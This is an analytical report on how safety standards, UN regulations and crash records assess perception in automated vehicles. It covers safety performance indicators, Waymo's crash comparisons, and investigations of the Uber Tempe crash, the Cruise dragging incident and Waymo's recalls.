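ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, defines an AI model as one that makes inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". That includes neural networks but leaves out software that only follows fixed rules. The definition in the European Union's AI Act is much broader, and Nolte and colleagues object that it could cover any sufficiently complex rule-based program.

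The developer must complete the vehicle's safety analysis before starting the ISO/PAS 8800 process. In the pedestrian example of Gauerhof and colleagues, the rule that the car shall stop at an occupied crossing would be an input to that process, and the detector's limit of one missed frame in five would be a requirement for the AI component. ISO/PAS 8800 requires that engineers be able to trace the detector's limit back to the stopping rule, but Nolte and colleagues note that it gives no specific method for doing so.

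Their 2025 position paper, with co-authors from Mercedes-Benz, the lorry maker MAN and other companies, argues that engineers should separate two sources of risk. The first is the open world, in which a vehicle will sooner or later meet something its developers did not foresee. This affects any automated vehicle, including one with no learned components. The second is specific to AI and includes gaps in the training data, large changes in output after small changes in input, and the difficulty of understanding why a network produced a particular result.

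Missing requirements and detection failures need different remedies. If a car drives into a flooded underpass because nobody wrote a requirement about standing water, retraining the detector will not help until someone decides what the car should do there. If the requirement exists but the detector fails to recognise water at dusk, the developer should look at the training data and the network.

Nolte and colleagues think that current standards and research separate "AI" and "non-AI" problems too sharply. For example, defining the range of possible inputs is often treated as an AI problem, although it is also a problem for rule-based software on an open road. They therefore want engineers to start from the behaviour expected of the whole vehicle and derive the requirements for its AI components from that. Their argument is methodological, and they call for further research to refine and validate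 it.

### How an SPI differs from a KPI

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous products that centres on the safety case. A safety case can become wrong after the vehicle enters service, because the traffic, software or weather differs from what the developers assumed. Safety performance indicators (SPIs) are meant to reveal this. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) describes them as important for complying with UL 4600.

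A key performance indicator (KPI), such as recall, measures how well a component performs. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is tied to a particular claim in the safety case and has a threshold at which that claim no longer holds. The same quantity can be both if a claim depends on it.

In a constructed example for pedestrian detection, the KPI is the detector's recall on a labelled test set, which rises from 94% to 95% after retraining. The claim in the safety case is that the car detects a pedestrian too late for comfortable braking on at most one in 100,000 approaches to an occupied crossing. The SPI is the rate of late detections in service. The team finds these by searching the vehicles' logs for pedestrians who were in clear view from 50 metres but whom the tracker detected only at 20 metres.

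Over 400,000 approaches, the claim allows an average of four late detections, but the logs contain 11. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, 11 or more would occur in only about one in 350 such periods. The team should therefore withdraw the claim or restrict where the car drives, even though the KPI has improved.

Most late detections end in hard braking, so this SPI can give a warning before anyone is hurt. Laxman and colleagues call such indicators "leading" and recommend attaching them to detailed, lower-level claims in the safety case. To find useful ones, engineers look for reasons each claim might be false. Laxman and colleagues demonstrated this method on a system that assists at construction sites.

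A pedestrian whom the car never detected leaves no track in its logs. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) discusses this problem for a pedestrian crossing. The probability of a missed detection would be the natural indicator, but a car cannot measure it directly while driving. The paper suggests substitutes, such as how much several networks disagree, and conditions known to affect perception, like weather, time of day and speed.

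Each substitute needs evidence that it tracks the true miss rate. Gottschalk and colleagues found that networks can agree on a mistake, and Patel and Jung's results give reason to doubt that an uncertainty cut-off chosen in clear weather still works in rain. People could instead review recordings for missed pedestrians, but to confirm a limit of one miss in 100,000 approaches, they would have to check about 300,000 approaches and find no misses.

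### The United Nations rules

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, WP.29 voted on two identical sets of rules because countries belong to two different agreements on vehicle regulation.

Members of the 1958 agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals. This version of the regulation is not yet in force. A notification dated 30 July gives members six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation takes effect in late January 2027.

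The 1998 agreement includes the United States, Canada and China, which do not belong to the first. Its version is a Global Technical Regulation, which has no direct effect on national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of the regulation and must give notice if it decides it cannot. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China plans mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements. The United States has so far issued only voluntary guidance. On 31 July, NHTSA invited comments on an update that may include a chapter on safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

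The rules impose duties on the system and its manufacturer but set no numerical limits on perception. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes the requirement that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving. Another clause requires that its driving "shall not cause a collision". The draft contained no quantitative performance requirements and did not require any particular technology.

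The UNECE rules on automated driving require the manufacturer to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on the road, and present a safety case. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report safety-relevant events. In March 2026, the co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The version adopted in June has the same basis, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as a safety-case approach in which manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk.

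A guidance document, which was still a draft in May, may provide more detail. It explains the requirements and gives examples but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, adds no new obligations. A follow-up working group will first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. The agenda includes SPIs, ISO 21448 and end-to-end systems.

### Perception disturbances in the Japanese framework

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) goes further into the causes of perception failures. Its fourth version, from March 2026, starts from an earlier UN principle that automated vehicles shall not cause injuries or deaths that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It divides possible accidents into four groups:

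| | Preventable | Not preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | The vehicle must avoid the accident | The vehicle should reduce the harm |
| Not foreseeable | Developers should learn from the event | Society deals with the harm, for example through insurance |

Only the first group is within the scope of the safety evaluation. Developers handle the other three on a best-effort basis.

The evaluation uses scenarios in which something disturbs normal driving. Traffic disturbances include another car cutting in. Vehicle disturbances affect the car's own motion. Perception disturbances affect what the sensors receive, and the framework models their physical causes separately for each type of sensor:

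| Sensor | Disturbances with their own model |
|---|---|
| Radar | Large differences in signal strength between objects; unwanted echoes from the road surface or from structures; changes in vertical angle; weak signals because of a vehicle's orientation |
| Lidar | Weakened signals from an object; noise; reflections from raindrops |
| Camera | Partly hidden objects; loss of fine detail and contrast; overexposure |

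The framework derives test scenarios from each model. This gives engineers a more systematic starting point than a general instruction to test in bad weather, because rain affects a lidar and a camera differently. It also helps them identify causes that two sensors share.

The framework also includes guidelines for checking whether a virtual environment reproduces each disturbance realistically. Lambertenghi and colleagues' four snow simulations produced widely different results, which showed that such checks are necessary.

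Such physical models cover only some of the ways a learned detector fails. In tests by Buerkle and colleagues, PointPillars missed a cyclist in plain view, with no obvious disturbance of the signal. A developer could also regard a new kind of miss as unforeseeable, which would exclude it from the evaluation. The scope of the evaluation therefore depends on how thoroughly developers must search for failures before they may call one unforeseeable.

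The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association likewise excludes situations where a danger is only beginning to develop, such as driving behind a lorry whose load looks likely to fall, because it regards anticipating such dangers as something manufacturers compete on. A car that recognises the loose load and keeps its distance would probably be safer, but it would get no credit for this in the evaluation.

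### How companies manage perception requirements

All these documents assume that developers write down clear requirements and keep them up to date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, studied whether they do. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers, mostly from the Swedish car industry, for about an hour each. They divided the transcripts into more than 800 labelled passages and grouped these into themes. They report 13 companies, but their list of interviewees contains 11 company names, two of them twice.

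Saeeda and Abraham conclude that written requirements often lag behind the software. Developers retrain a model or give it a new ability, such as predicting where a pedestrian will walk, before anyone has updated the accuracy thresholds or decided how much uncertainty is acceptable. The new function then has no acceptance criterion, while tests of the old functions accumulate. New sensors cause similar problems, because a change in range or resolution affects many requirements. An engineering manager said that tests used to come only from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, but now differ from country to country.

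The researchers call the accumulated gaps "requirements debt". Their study makes it plausible that such gaps are common, but sixteen interviews cannot show how common, and nobody checked the companies' documents. Several quotations in the paper describe fast-changing technology without mentioning outdated requirements, so the link between the two rests partly on the researchers' interpretation.

Schubert and colleagues report that the teams in a German research project with four prototype vehicles had trouble communicating throughout, and that it was often unclear who needed which information about performance indicators. The researchers propose a process in which safety engineers work down from the claims about the vehicle, while the experts for each function work up from that function's known weaknesses.

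### Who should set the thresholds

The best reason to leave perception thresholds to developers is that systems with the same score can carry very different risks. In the stopped-car example, the miss rate that would meet the crash target depended almost entirely on whether the misses were independent. A legal minimum for recall would have to assume one pattern of misses, along with a particular tracker, braking system and type of road, so it would be too strict for some vehicles and far too lenient for others. End-to-end systems may not produce an object list that such a limit could apply to.

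Fixed thresholds could also discourage better designs. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports the draft's focus on performance-based rather than prescriptive requirements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, wants regulators to define safety objectives and let manufacturers choose how to meet them. Its members would benefit from that freedom, but the technical argument against fixed thresholds does not depend on their interests.

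The objection is that developers would in effect assess their own work, because they choose the assumptions that connect perception errors to crashes. In the two stopped-car calculations, those assumptions affected the results more than the difference between the detectors did. If Saeeda and Abraham are right, some companies also lack up-to-date acceptance criteria.

The draft requires the system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", but the Alliance objects that nobody has defined a measurable baseline for such a driver. The draft also does not specify how much validation is sufficient. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so the United States could not easily adopt these clauses as they stand. The Alliance asks for measurable acceptance criteria based on driving scenarios.

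Its two demands are compatible if the numbers apply to the vehicle's behaviour and manufacturers stay free to choose their components. For example, a regulator could set a maximum collision rate for approaches to an occupied crossing without specifying the perception system's recall. It would then have to examine how the manufacturer estimates the collision rate from its perception tests, including how often the car meets such crossings, how long missed detections last and which SPI would show that the estimate was wrong.

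## What crash records and investigations show

Once enough driverless cars are on the road, researchers can check an estimated collision rate against actual crashes, without using any perception metric. Investigators can also examine individual crashes to find where the system failed.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and it counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

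| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rates as exact, which they are not. For injury crashes, Waymo assumes that 32% of human crashes are not reported to police and raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%, which is outside the interval. The choice of benchmark therefore affects the result more than chance does, although no plausible correction would eliminate the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

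Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. The United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the first figure would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

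Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of their minimum of 275 million miles, and one death would raise the minimum to about 435 million. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

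### Independent and peer-reviewed comparisons

Waymo's page uses the method of a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, published a separate check in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which made up only 22% of 736 crashes.

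Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The uncertainty interval for that reduction, counting only chance, is about 59% to 75%. Crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81% lower overall, close to Waymo's own figure. Judging which crashes a person would have reported is subjective. But Waymo's figure relies on a different judgement, so the agreement on injuries is reassuring.

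Comparisons based on insurance claims don't rely on police reports. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

All these results concern one company. Other operators must report crashes but do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes these operators by comparing the mix of crash types. This method does not require mileage, but it cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than human drivers do.

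### From crash types back to perception

Waymo also breaks its injury crashes down by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

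With seven pedestrian crashes, the upper end of a 95% interval is about 14, or one per 19 million miles. Perception errors cannot have led to pedestrian injuries more often than that on these roads, whatever caused the seven crashes.

A fleet's crash rate does not determine its detector's recall. A cautious planner, a low speed or a pedestrian who steps back can make a missed detection harmless. Waymo's cars are also designed to keep to the speed limit, are never impaired by alcohol, and can request help from remote staff. A fleet with better perception and a more aggressive planner could have the same crash rate.

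Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the injury crashes expected for human drivers. Many may be the fault of the driver behind. Needless braking after a false detection could also contribute, but the totals do not show how often either was a factor.

Even for a single crash, it can be unclear which component was responsible. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. A detector can see little of a hidden child, and many test protocols would exclude that child when calculating recall. Deciding how fast the car should drive past parked vehicles at school drop-off time is part of planning.

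### New software and new cities

Waymo combines all its software versions in one record because dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes to compare. The reduction in injury crashes was 80% after 7.1 million miles and is 82% now, so Waymo's process for developing and releasing software has produced consistent results so far. This is some reason to expect the next version to be safe, although the record does not test that version.

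Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would need about four weeks without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that a new version has a lower serious-crash rate than human drivers. Detecting that the new version is worse than the old one would take much longer, because at its past crash rate the fleet would have a serious crash only about every 23 weeks. If an update doubled that rate, the average interval would fall to 11 weeks, and the next update might arrive before anyone noticed the increase.

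A crash record from one city is also imperfect evidence about another. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rates are 0.56 and 0.67. The reduction is larger in San Francisco mainly because the benchmark is higher there. In Atlanta, 5.4 million miles were enough to show a reduction in injury crashes. After 8.6 million miles there, Waymo has had no serious crashes, compared with about 1.9 expected for human drivers. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. None of the five areas has much snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in snow.

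### Tempe, March 2018

Investigators can trace a failure from the sensors to the brakes, which they cannot do from crash rates. But they examine few cases, chosen because something went wrong. Their findings show how a system can fail but not how often, because they leave out drives in which the same weakness did no harm.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed what the car's software had registered.

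| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the next lane and stationary in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
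| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system first detected the pedestrian from about 107 metres away. At 44 mph, the car needed only about 28 metres to stop under the hardest braking its software allowed. But whenever the system changed its classification of her, the prediction software discarded her earlier positions and could no longer detect her sideways movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The designers had also not included crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

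Recall for this encounter would depend on the matching rule. It would be close to 100% if any detection counts, because the system tracked her until the crash, but zero if the class has to match, because the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Neither figure would show that the software discarded her track history, which is the kind of failure that Piazzoni and colleagues later simulated.

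When the software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing needless hard braking. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the designers had not programmed the car to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. If the brakes had responded instantly and at the permitted maximum when the software recognised the danger, the impact speed would have been roughly 17 mph.

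The car was supposed to have two other safeguards. One was Volvo's built-in emergency brake, which Uber had switched off. In Volvo's own simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The other safeguard was the safety operator, who was looking down at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

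Uber then made the software keep an object's history after reclassification and removed the braking delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, a later version classified the woman correctly from 88 metres and braked in time. The simulation shows that the changes dealt with this crash, but it is weak evidence about others. Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times without a fatal crash. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, but the company had not added the missing requirement.

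### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

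The robotaxi began tracking the woman 38 seconds before hitting her. It lost track of her two seconds before impact and then identified her only intermittently. If tracking was unbroken until it lost her, the system tracked her for about 95% of those 38 seconds. The timing of the misses mattered more than their share of the total, as it did for the two detectors that each had 90% recall.

Besides losing the track, the robotaxi's software did not account for the possibility that the woman and the other car might collide, even though its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision almost five seconds before impact. When she entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, immediate braking would still have avoided contact. The robotaxi did not command braking until half a second later, in response to an unidentified obstacle, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

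The system then misclassified the impact as a side collision, for which it was programmed to pull over. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could assess the scene. One of its cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Test sets from ordinary traffic are unlikely to include people trapped under the car, so a good benchmark score would be weak evidence of performance on this task. The car failed a vehicle-level requirement that it stay still after a possible collision with a person until someone has checked where that person is.

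Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the crash involved the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. Quinn Emanuel stressed that it would not have happened without the human driver. Koopman accepts this but argues that robotaxis must expect other people's mistakes, which is the more useful view for a safety case.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, the company estimated that, without the update, a similar crash that might seriously injure someone could have happened about once every 10 million to 100 million miles. This hazard alone would equal about half the human rate of serious crashes in Waymo's comparison if it occurred every 10 million miles, and about a twentieth if it occurred every 100 million.

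### Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Three Waymo recalls differ in how detection related to the vehicle's behaviour. Waymo described them in its filings to NHTSA: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Recall | What the cars did | Likely result of a detection test | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
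| School buses, December 2025 | Stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on while it was still signalling | Bus found | Prediction and right-of-way decisions |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Slowed for flood water but did not stop | Water found | Response to the hazard |
| Freeway construction zones, July 2026 | Entered the zones at speed | Closure signs missed in some cases | Recognition, priorities or both |

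The school-bus problem came from an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After a car had yielded to a bus, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and moved it out of the way. A better bus detector would not have helped. Waymo's engineers identified the cause while analysing a rise in such events, and the company installed a correction in November 2025. Police had issued 12 citations, but there had been no collisions, so a crash count would not have revealed the problem, though an SPI for illegal passing could have.

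That correction may have been incomplete. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether it had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it.

The flooding recall resembles the underpass example in Nolte and colleagues' argument about missing requirements, except that the car recognised the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, but continued at reduced speed. As a temporary remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain instead of changing the detector, keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where the flood risk was high.

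Waymo attributes the construction-zone problem to its cars wrongly prioritising other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone, so it is unclear how much of the problem was due to perception. The remedy addressed both possibilities and also made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but in November California barred its robotaxis from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's motor vehicle department said three of them had driven into closed construction areas on separate occasions. Days later, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and said it knew of no resulting collisions or injuries.

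These failures also came in clusters. Five of the spring incidents happened in Phoenix on one day, and seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on another day. The usual confidence intervals for crash rates assume independent events, but cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place. Waymo's published comparison would not have counted any resulting crashes, because it excludes freeways.
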